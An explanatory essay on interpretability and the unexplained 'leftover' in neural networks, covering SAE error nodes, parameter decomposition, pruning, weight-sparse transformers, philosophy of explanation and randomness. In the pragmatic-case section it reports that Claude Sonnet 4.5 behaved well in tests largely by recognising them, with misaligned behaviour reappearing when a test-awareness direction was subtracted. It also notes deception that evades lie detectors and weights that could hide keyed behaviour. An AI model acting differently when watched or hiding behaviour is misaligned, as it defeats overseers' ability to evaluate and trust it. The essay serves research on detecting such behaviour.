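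These figures cannot be converted into one another or combined to estimate how much of a network remains unexplained. The last, for example, is the researchers' own judgement of whether an explanation gave them useful insight.

### What the errors do in circuits

Researchers often use features to trace a *circuit*, the sequence of steps by which a network produces a particular output. To keep the circuit accurate, they add *error nodes*, which carry whatever the features leave out. Shi and colleagues describe circuits for subject-verb agreement that Marks and colleagues built from SAE latents. In a small Pythia model, about 100 latents explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. But when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed. Their circuits therefore relied heavily on error nodes that nobody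 had interpreted.

Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs, which use *transcoders*, also contain error nodes. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. With the error nodes included, a graph exactly reproduces the model's output on the prompt it was built for. This match does not show that the features explain the output, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss, however poor the features are.

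Researchers can learn more from a graph by measuring how much of the influence from input to output avoids its error nodes. That share was 37 per cent with a separate transcoder for each layer and 61 per cent with transcoders whose latents can write to several layers. Most of this improvement seems to come from shorter paths. The average path length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, while the share of influence that avoids error nodes at each step rose only from 78 to 80 per cent. Compounding each share over the average path length gives about 40 and 60 per cent, close to the reported figures.

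Later experimenters studied what the error nodes do in Gemma 2 2B. The model had to choose a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". The experimenters replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages, except in the final two layers. On a scale where 1 is the performance of the full model and 0 is its performance with all of its parts averaged, the score fell to 0.13. Restoring the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. The experimenters suggested that errors in earlier layers contain intermediate steps that the model uses to compute these features.

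A less interesting possibility is that, without the errors, the SAE reconstructions are so unlike normal activations that later layers stop working properly. Restoring the errors would then only undo damage that the SAE caused. Recovery alone cannot rule this out, since adding the complete error back to a reconstruction recreates the original activation by definition.

A better test replaces the errors with those from a sentence that needs the other verb form. In the Gemma experiment, this swap made the model favour the other verb form. It should not have this effect if the errors only kept activations within their normal range, so the errors seem to carry information about the sentence. Part of their effect could still come from damage by the SAE. Testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the errors separately would help estimate how much, because Engels and colleagues attribute the nonlinear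 part mainly to the SAE.

### Dividing the weights instead

*Parameter decomposition* avoids reconstruction error in the activations by dividing the network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. The two-by-two matrix from earlier had a large piece that adds the inputs and a small piece that depends on their difference. A low-rank approximation discards the small piece, but parameter decomposition keeps both, and the analyst determines which pieces each input needs. The analyst can remove the small piece when the two inputs are equal, and the large piece when they are equal in size but opposite in sign, because the removed piece contributes nothing in either case. The small piece is therefore not a leftover, since it has a role on particular inputs.

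Shi and colleagues trace three versions of the method. Attribution-based parameter decomposition aims to express the weights as a sum of simple pieces, with only a few needed for any one input. It recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks, including some with overlapping features. Stochastic parameter decomposition needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. It uses pieces that each read one direction and write one direction within a single matrix, and it trains them by partly removing the unneeded ones at random. A mechanism that spans several matrices is therefore split into many pieces, which the analyst still has to group.

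The latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (2026), searches for the most damaging way to remove the pieces marked as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. They divided the 28 million parameters outside the embeddings into 38,912 pieces, of which about 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use. This number hardly changed when they allowed half as many pieces or up to four times as many. With transcoders on the same model, the number of active latents grew with dictionary size. The stable count suggests that the method is less prone than transcoders to splitting one mechanism into many.

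The pieces add up to the original weights, but this does not show that every piece has a purpose, because they must also account for any noise left from the random start or from training. The pieces that the method marks as unimportant on a given input are another form of leftover. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the decomposition so that removing any combination of these should be safe, but after 320 steps of searching they could still find combinations whose removal drastically changed the model's output. An account that uses only the important pieces therefore does not yet guarantee what the network does, for much the same reason that pessimal ablation weakened the compact proofs.

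Researchers also hope that parameter decomposition will separate useful connections from interference, which contaminates the virtual weights between overlapping features. Nobody has yet tested this on a network where the interference is known. Shi and colleagues also say the method assumes that mechanisms combine by addition in the weights, an assumption that Olah, Turner and Conerly questioned in their report on interference.

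## The view that the leftover should be trained or cut away

Some researchers would change the network so that an explanation has less to leave out, whereas proofs, estimates and better tools all take the trained network as given. Training rewards good predictions but not tidiness, so a network can end up with many small weights that do nothing useful and still complicate every proof about it. A weight of exactly zero needs no bound or estimate. Developers decide how to train their models, so they could choose a method that leaves fewer of these small weights. Proposals range in severity from deleting parts of a finished network to training a new one under tight restrictions.

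### Cutting parts out of a finished network

Engineers prune networks to make them smaller and faster, often by setting the smallest weights to zero. This can often remove more than 90 per cent of the weights with little loss of accuracy. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, deleted weak singular directions instead. They replaced one weight matrix at a time with a low-rank approximation and searched for the matrix and the amount of reduction that gave the best results on a task.

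In some cases, deletion improved the model. GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, answered 13.3 per cent of the factual questions in the CounterFact test. Removing part of a single late layer raised this to 24.1 per cent, with no further training. The gains came mainly from MLP layers near the end of the network, while cuts to early MLP layers did harm. Llama 2 improved by only two percentage points on the same test, and GPT-J did not improve on another test, HotpotQA.

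The deleted directions may not have been pure noise, even though these results seem to suggest they were. When Sharma and colleagues kept only these weak directions in the matrix, the model answered with common words such as "the", or with a wrong answer of the right kind. GPT-J's perplexity on ordinary text also rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after the cut, which means its predictions became slightly worse.

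Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, explain why deleting useful information can raise a score. They trained a small transformer on sequences in which a trigger token came before the correct answer half the time and before a fixed generic token the other half. The attention layers learned to find the answer, and an MLP layer learned the generic token. Without that MLP layer, the model gave the correct answer with probability of about 0.98. A version with no MLP layers stored the generic association in a weak singular direction of an attention matrix.

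Something similar happens in Pythia-1B. After "Madrid is located in", the full model gives "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. Rank reduction lowers "the" to 0.027 and raises "Spain" to 0.300. The full model also places Madrid in Spain, since it continues the sentence with "the north of Spain". The reduction made a common phrasing less likely, which helps on a test that accepts only one word.

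On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the benefit depended on how many worked examples the prompt contained. Chen and colleagues report these accuracies before and after the cut:

| Model | One example | Eight examples (standard) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1% | 82.7 → 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1% | 56.0 → 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6% | 79.7 → 77.0% |

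With eight examples to show the expected kind of answer, the models did better when they kept the deleted directions.

A faster version of the method also depends on the task. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, use 100 examples to calculate how the loss $L$ responds to each singular value $\sigma_i$ of a matrix:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i}=u_i^T G\,v_i$$

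Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the output and input directions for $\sigma_i$, and $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix. The calculation shows which matrices have weak directions that hurt performance on those examples. The method raised accuracy by up to 24.6 percentage points on GPT-J and RoBERTa, both old models by 2025. Sreeram and colleagues think it mostly adapts a model to the style of a task's prompts, which would explain why so few examples are enough. A direction that hurts on one task may be useful on another, so these gains don't show that developers could safely delete the weak directions for every purpose. Weak directions also matter in the matrix that produces the logits, according to *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026).

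### Fine-tuning a network towards its explanation

Deletion is abrupt, and the rest of the network has no chance to adjust. A gentler method is to continue training with a penalty on whatever the explanation leaves out. In its simplest form, the new loss would be

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|W-W_{\text{expl}}\|^2$$

where $W$ is a weight matrix, $W_{\text{expl}}$ is the part of it that the explanation describes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term protects performance while the second shrinks the leftover.

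Shrinking the leftover could help a proof about the largest-number network. The noise in its attention scores is a product of four leftover matrices. The fastest useful method put an upper bound of 97 on this noise, while the true maximum was 1.85. If fine-tuning made the query and key leftovers each four times smaller, the product would shrink by a factor of 16, lowering the bound to about 6.1 and the true maximum to about 0.12. The bound would still be 52 times too high, but the proof could tolerate it without the analyst having to understand why the noise cancels.

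Gross told Filan in 2025 that he was advising projects to test whether fine-tuning could suppress noise enough for proofs to succeed. There seem to be no published results yet. The closest published work changes the tool used to explain the model. In one example, researchers trained a crosscoder to have fewer interactions between its features and left the language model unchanged.

The method also needs a good explanation to start with. The penalty applies equally to noise and to undiscovered mechanisms, and the task loss preserves such a mechanism only if the training examples require it often enough. If an explanation covers common inputs but not rare ones, fine-tuning towards it could remove the network's ability to handle the rare ones.

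### When one circuit's noise is another circuit's signal

In the example above, only the query and key leftovers shrank. The embeddings have leftovers too, but the network uses the embeddings for two purposes. To compute attention scores, it needs only the size of each number, so every other direction in the embeddings is noise for that purpose. But to copy a number to the output, it has to distinguish that number from 63 others, and it may need those other directions. Shrinking them would make the attention scores cleaner but could make the copying worse.

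For this harder case, Gross suggested replacing the random arrangement of directions with a systematic one. Mathematicians know many suitable arrangements. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, for example, they can construct more than 500,000 directions of length 1, no two of which overlap by more than 1/32 (about 0.03). Among 10,000 random directions in the same space, the worst pair typically overlaps by almost 0.2.

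Suppose a developer assigned each of 10,000 features to one of the constructed directions and trained the network to use them. The analyst would then compare each learned direction only with its assigned one, which takes 10,000 comparisons instead of about 50 million. If none is further than $\delta$ from its assigned direction, no two learned directions can overlap by more than

$$\frac{1}{32}+2\delta+\delta^2$$

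With $\delta=0.01$, this is about 0.05. The calculation is easy, but training a network this way may be difficult. Networks may place features at particular angles for a reason, such as separating features that often occur together, and a fixed arrangement could prevent this. The developer would also need to know the features in advance. Gross presents the idea as a direction for research and has not described a working method.

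### Adding noise of a known size

In an online discussion of the compact proofs, a reader proposed adding random noise to every neuron, or to the residual stream between layers, during both training and use. Any mechanism the network relies on would then have to be strong enough to work despite the noise. Training would also need to penalise large activations, since the network could otherwise drown out the noise by scaling up all its signals.

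A standard formula from information theory shows what this would achieve. If a signal along one direction has an average squared size of at most $S$, and the added noise is normally distributed with variance $N$, each use of that direction can transmit at most

$$C=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)\ \text{bits}$$

A signal three times as large as the noise can carry up to 1.66 bits per use, but one a tenth as large as the noise can carry only about 0.007 bits, so sending one bit would take roughly 140 uses. An unexplained signal this weak may or may not have structure, but a single use of it can carry almost no information to later layers.

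This replaces a leftover whose properties are unknown with noise whose properties are known. The developer chooses the variance of the added noise and makes it independent at every neuron, so the presumption of independence is true for it by design. Estimates like ARC's could then account for the noise's effect. This would help less with a worst-case proof, because normally distributed noise has no maximum size. Rounding the weights during training has a somewhat similar effect, but it limits the information in each weight rather than in each path through the network.

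The analyst would have to measure signals carefully, because weak ones can add up. If the same signal appears in 1,000 neurons, at one-tenth of the noise level in each, a later layer can average them to get a signal about three times as large as the remaining noise. Attention can do the same across many tokens. The test must therefore cover every direction and every repetition, not just single neurons. The reader also pointed out that noise adds a new nonlinearity that the network could use, since small changes in a signal's strength have uneven effects near the noise level. The proposal included no experiment, so how much performance would drop is unknown.

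### Training with most weights at zero

The most developed version of this view comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers from scratch to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron is then connected to only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

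To see whether this made the models easier to explain, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models that predicted code equally well. When they removed a circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on that circuit's task collapsed.

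The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The main components have 41 connections, so a full account of what those components do would also have to explain the other 32.

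Another circuit determines whether a list should close with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because the average falls as the list grows. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 that one bracket gives among 10. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does close long nested lists with too few brackets, as do dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than a small circuit alone.

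The individual weights are also easier to describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test a rule $f$, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

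$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of the original model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight deleted everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss with it restored where the rule applies. A good rule should recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else should recover at most 25 per cent. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, and to keep working on ten new samples.

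In OpenAI's sparse model, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed the test. A second sparse model, trained on children's stories, reached 9.6 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for a dense model of the same design. This is a large improvement, but at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in both sparse models have no reliable short description. Some of these weights have too little effect to measure. The test is also fairly lenient in one respect, since a weight can pass if a rule describes when it matters, even if the rule does not explain what the weight does.

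Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because today's chips multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights predict better and have smaller circuits, but the team has not scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method is a very straightforward way to rule out interference weights but comes "at a terrible cost". The team does not expect anyone to train frontier models this way.

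### Whether the explanation applies to the original network

The main objection to all of these methods is that the edited network is a different network. For example, someone relying on an explanation of the rank-reduced Pythia-1B would predict "Spain" as the next word after "Madrid is located in", but the original model gives "the" a higher probability. Two networks can also behave alike for different reasons, and Gross and colleagues note that models with similar training and performance may have very different weights.

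An analyst could show that an explanation of the edited network also holds for the original by proving that the edit was too small to change the answers. That proof would still require a bound on the effect of the leftover that the edit removed.

The objection doesn't apply if developers deploy the edited network and discard the original, which is the case Gross has in mind when he says that proofs may be feasible for models that people are willing to change. But it applies fully when someone wants to know what an existing model is doing, for example because millions of people already use it.

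For that purpose, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. As part of the training, they joined the first layers of one model to the remaining layers of the other and trained the combination to match the dense model's output. In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with the other type of mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

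These early results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but they don't rule out that the dense model has another mechanism for the same task. The team also points out that each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Whatever the bridge fails to translate is an SAE error, so part of the leftover has moved from the network into the bridge.

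The same doubt arises within the sparse models, because a circuit is an edited version of the network it comes from. Circuits are selected for small size and good performance on the task, and a subset of the network could achieve both while computing the answer differently from the full network. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori replicated the main results but also presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' computations. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test than freezing the other parts at their averages. The bracket circuit has better support than most, because the failure predicted from it also occurred in the full model.

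A sparse copy of a whole frontier model would be far too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest building bridged models only for narrow and important kinds of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This would explain only the behaviour that people are worried about and leave most of the frontier model unexplained.

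## The view that the leftover needs no explanation

Some researchers think it is acceptable to leave most of a frontier model unexplained. Scientists rarely explain every detail of what they study, and people usually want an explanation of a network for a limited purpose. Philosophers of science have worked out criteria for when an explanation may leave details out, and these can be applied to networks too.

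### Why scientists don't explain every measurement

Lead melts at about 327 °C, but nobody learns this from a single thermometer reading. Bogen and Woodward (1988) point out in *Saving the Phenomena* that repeated readings differ slightly, because each depends on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer and how quickly the observer notices the melting. Scientists average the readings and report how uncertain the average is. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts near 327 °C, but no theory explains why a particular reading was 327.4 °C.

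Bogen and Woodward call the readings *data* and the melting point a *phenomenon*. Phenomena are stable and turn up in many settings, while data depend on the accidental details of one experiment. Theories explain phenomena, and data only provide evidence for those phenomena. Most of the data may not even provide evidence. In 1973, when physicists at the CERN laboratory detected weak neutral currents, a type of particle interaction, they relied on about 100 of some 290,000 photographs.

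An analyst could similarly treat "this head attends to larger numbers" as the phenomenon and the exact weights as data. But scientists have to know a lot about noise before they can ignore it. The average reading is a good estimate of the melting point if the small errors are independent, similar in size, as likely to be positive as negative, and additive. Physicists at CERN also had to rule out other interactions that leave the same kind of tracks as neutral currents.

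The comparison is also weak because thermometer errors come from the measurement and don't affect the temperature at which lead melts, whereas a network's leftover weights help compute its output. Those weights are the same on every run, so averaging over repeated runs does not remove them. The comparison fits better for errors introduced by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), since it is a measuring instrument.

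### Patterns with noise in them

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, discusses pictures made of 900 black or white dots. A program printed five black bars in each picture but got some of the dots wrong at random. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the picture that is shorter than a list of all its dots. One such description states the bar pattern and then lists the exceptions. If a fraction $q$ of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about

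$$900\,\big[-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\big]\ \text{bits}$$

This is 73 bits when 1 per cent of the dots are wrong and 730 bits when 25 per cent are. At 50 per cent it is the full 900, so mentioning the bars doesn't make the description any shorter.

An exact copy requires sending every exception, but for other purposes "bars with 25 per cent noise", or just "bars", is enough.

Dennett then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the bars and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes, but his predictions take much more work. Suppose they win or lose one pound on each bet, and Jones is wrong a third of the time and Brown 5 per cent of the time. Jones gains 33 pence per bet on average and Brown gains 90. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one, Jones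 earns slightly more.

So it can be reasonable to ignore a leftover that has structure. But in this example no mistake costs more than a pound. If a few mistakes cost thousands, Jones would need to know when they occur, and Brown's extra work might be worthwhile. Dennett lists "how dangerous errors are" among the things to consider when choosing between a simple pattern and a more accurate one.

*Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* argues, against Bogen and Woodward, that any data set can be divided into a simple pattern and some amount of noise. If so, a pattern is not a feature of the world just because an analyst has found such a division. People who study networks have an advantage here, since they can alter either the pattern or the noise and see how the output changes.

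### Leaving out what makes no difference

The philosopher Michael Strevens gives a stricter rule in his book *Depth* (2008). He starts with a full causal account of an event and removes every detail the account does not need to imply the event. The details that remain are the *difference-makers*. Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, illustrates this with Sam, who is sick after eating a carton of raw eggs. The time Sam bought the eggs makes no difference, so the explanation is better without it.

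Strevens's rule also explains why false assumptions can be harmless. The standard explanation of Boyle's law, which says that a gas's pressure times its volume stays roughly constant, assumes that gas molecules never collide. Real molecules collide all the time, but the model still works for this purpose, as Crooked Timber's *Idealisations in Economics* explains. A factor can affect the exact value of a quantity without affecting its rough value.

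How much an explanation can leave out depends on the question. Weatherson describes four competing petrol stations on one corner that nearly always charge the same price. Economists explain this by assuming that customers can find out every price without effort. The actual effort is small enough that the explanation works. But the same assumption would ruin an explanation of why the stations put up such large price signs, because the signs are there to reduce that effort.

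Not everyone agrees that leaving out details improves an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Elliott Sober thinks the worst extra detail can do is explain too much. The entry also raises the practical problem of how anyone can tell that an explanation meets Strevens's conditions without knowing the underlying physics in detail. Physicists can sometimes show that details don't matter. For example, magnets and fluids behave alike near certain critical temperatures, and a method called renormalisation shows that most of their differences are irrelevant to this behaviour.

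Strevens's rule also assumes that analysts can separate the parts that matter from those that don't, which *Models Don't Decompose That Way* challenges. In the largest-number network, for example, the same directions in the embeddings may be noise for one circuit and necessary for another.

Existing explanations of AI systems often fail such tests. *SIDEs* (2024) applied a similar account of idealisation to two popular kinds of explanation and found that unjustified simplifications were common in both. One kind ranks the parts of an input by importance, and the other describes a change to the input that would have changed the output.

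### The pragmatic case

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers choose a *proxy task*, a measurable test that stands in for a problem they expect with future AI systems, and try the simplest methods first. It recommends judging even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on such tasks, "not approximation error".

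Their experience with SAEs helped persuade them. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but they did not know what a nonzero error meant or how low it had to be. They learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. For example, they expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to work better than others on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this mostly proved false. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signals for whether it can recall facts about a person or thing.

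Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to zero, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Directions from SAEs worked no better than this simple method, and the researchers understood very little of what else was happening in the model.

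The unexplained part still matters here. Nanda and colleagues point out that the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting the direction could have caused the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. They doubt that this happened, but say that researchers must check for it. Checking requires knowing more about this direction, but not about the whole network.

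Nanda and colleagues think networks have some clear structure that determines the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. They do not claim that the leftover is random, and they note that larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones left as error. They are in much the same position as Jones would be after hearing about Brown's pattern. They know that some of the noise has structure, but they expect to achieve more with the simpler pattern.

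This approach gives up strong guarantees. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the guarantees some people want. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* accepts that the errors in current tools prevent very confident conclusions, and recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several.

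Proxy tasks can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly admits to lying in its reasoning. It could score very well on a test made of such cases and still miss more careful deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a task might differ from the real problem.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse transformers, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to finding a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time. Programmers who switch to a debugger, which shows the program's internal state as it runs, often discover several wrong assumptions at once, including some they didn't know they had made. An analyst who tests only specific hypotheses about a network may never notice such mistakes.

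Gao also argues that future systems may differ greatly from current ones, and that researchers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. Gao says many pragmatic methods are certain to fail eventually, and that the people using them only hope the methods will last long enough.

Gao also disagrees that progress towards full understanding is hard to measure. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from a written explanation of it and check how well the network still performs, or they can test circuits with causal scrubbing. Every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and can make them stricter as methods improve. This doesn't fully answer the DeepMind team's doubt, since a better score may still not show what the explanation can be used for. Gao accepts that full understanding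 might be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

One reader replied to Gao that a perfect answer to any question about a network requires an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the network would change the answer. The reader thought people could never make such an argument, because a network contains too much detail. The reader thought a good approximate argument might be possible, but saw little difference between settling for one and being pragmatic.

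This reply does not address the position of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which released its AlgZoo models partly in response to the debate. ARC argues that ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily do the same tasks as AlgZoo's tiny networks, so ARC considers understanding the tiny networks practically a prerequisite for understanding the large models.

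ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". Its explanations need not be readable, but estimates made from them must include the leftover's effect. ARC expects that even partial success could be useful, for example in estimating the probability of rare behaviour.

### One leftover and three questions

Strevens's rule allows an analyst to leave out whatever makes no difference to the question at hand. The ten-parameter AlgZoo model, which has to pick the smaller of two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, shows how much can depend on the question. The obvious explanation is that it compares them. When the numbers are close together, its choice depends on whether

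$$\Delta=a_0x_0-a_1x_1$$

is positive or negative. The leftover is the mismatch of about one part in 2,048 between $a_0$ and $a_1$, without which the explanation would be exactly right.

Suppose $a_0$ is 1 and $a_1$ is $1+1/2048$. If the inputs are $x_0=1.0002$ and $x_1=1$, the first number is larger, so $\Delta$ should be positive. But it comes to about −0.0003, and the network picks the wrong number. The importance of this error depends on what the analyst wants to know:

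| Question | Answer if the leftover is ignored | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the network on random pairs? | 100% | About 99.992% |
| Is it right on every pair of different numbers? | Yes | No |
| How accurate is it on pairs that differ by less than one part in 2,048? | 100% | About 50% |

The last figure assumes that either number is equally likely to be larger. The network then gets nearly every such pair right when one number is larger and nearly every pair wrong when the other is.

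The analyst can ignore the leftover when answering the first question, but it determines the answers to the other two. ARC could establish this because it had worked out from the weights what the two coefficients do. Someone who set the coefficients equal and compared the two versions on a thousand random pairs would probably have seen no difference, and might have concluded that the leftover never matters.

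In large models, researchers usually have only this second kind of evidence. It is enough for many of the tasks that Nanda and colleagues have in mind, because researchers can answer a question about typical behaviour by measuring an effect on suitable inputs, without explaining the remaining weights. The evidence is better for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If subtracting the direction did not itself cause the misbehaviour, Anthropic's researchers could conclude from a rate of 8 per cent that the original result of zero was misleading. But if the rate had stayed at zero, the model could still have been recognising the tests through activations that the researchers had not examined.

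## How to tell whether the leftover is random

ARC's estimates are reliable only if the leftover behaves like random numbers, but people who look for missing features expect much of it to be non-random. So far, researchers have mostly used "noise" to mean that nobody has found a pattern. A proper test requires choosing a definition of randomness, because mathematicians have more than one.

### Randomness as the lack of a shorter description

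Ten fair coin tosses are as likely to give 0101010101 as 1001011100, but only the first string seems to follow a rule. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews how mathematicians turned this impression into a definition. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops. A very short program can print "01" a million times, so the resulting string has low complexity. A string of $n$ bits is random in this sense if no program much shorter than $n$ bits can print it.

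Most strings are random because there are too few short programs to print them all. If coin tosses produce a string, the chance that some program can describe it in at least $c$ fewer bits is below $2^{-c}$. For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million. So a description that saves 20 bits on a leftover is strong evidence that the leftover isn't random, provided the count includes every bit of the description. ARC's surprise accounting follows the same rule.

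Trained weights probably contain both structure and randomness. Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate the two in a single string. The analyst describes a set $S$ that contains the string, and then states which member of the set it is. The *structure function* gives the fewest bits needed for the second step when the description of the set can use at most $\alpha$ bits:

$$h_x(\alpha)=\min_{S}\{\log_2|S|\;:\;x\in S,\ K(S)\le\alpha\}$$

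Suppose a string of 1,000 bits has 100 ones in random places. If we describe only its length, it could be any string of 1,000 bits, and picking it out takes 1,000 bits. About ten more bits are enough to state that it has exactly 100 ones, and picking it out from the strings that fit then takes only 464 bits. After that, each further bit of description saves only about one bit, so the ten bits are the structure and the 464 are the noise.

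In the same way, an explanation of a network describes the set of all networks that fit it. If the leftover is random, the real network is a typical member of that set. A compact proof has to hold for the worst member it cannot rule out, while a heuristic estimate gives roughly the accuracy of a typical member.

### Why nobody can prove that a leftover is random

An analyst can prove that a string has structure by producing a short program that prints it, but nobody can prove that a particular long string has no structure. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that every formal system of proof has a limit $L$, and that it cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above $L$, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. Suppose a system could prove that some string has a complexity above a million bits. A program could then search all possible proofs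 until it found one of this kind, and print the string. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the proof.

Finzi and colleagues say the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. The four leftover matrices in the largest-number network have 6,144 entries, or nearly 200,000 bits at 32 bits each. Even if the entries were perfectly random, nobody could prove it, so tests can only rule randomness out.

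Software generates the network's initial weights from a short seed, and it can generate the training lists from a seed too. The training program and its seeds would then reproduce every weight, and together they could be much shorter than the network. By Kolmogorov's definition, very little of the network would then be random, even in the parts that look like noise. But the training program is useless as an explanation, because using it means training the network again.

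### Randomness for an observer with limited computation

Cryptographers use a definition of randomness that depends on how much computation the observer has. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short seed into a long string that no efficient program can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. Such generators exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. JAX, a software library for training networks, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

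Pseudorandom numbers can replace truly random ones in almost any practical calculation. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a sorting program. If it ran noticeably slower on pseudorandom lists than on random ones, its running time would be an efficient way to tell them apart, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out. Likewise, if a network's leftover is pseudorandom, the rest of the network should work much as it would with random numbers instead, unless it also contains the key. A designer could use that exception to hide behaviour.

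*Epiplexity* extends this idea from randomness to structure. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, it uses the program $P^*$ that gives the shortest total description among all programs that run within the limit:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\}$$

Each program assigns a probability to every possible $X$. The length of the best program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity, which measures structure. The other term, $\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what remains unpredictable. Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. For an observer with unlimited computation, the output contains only 256 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues proved that for an observer limited to efficient programs, the output's time-bounded entropy is almost the full million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero.

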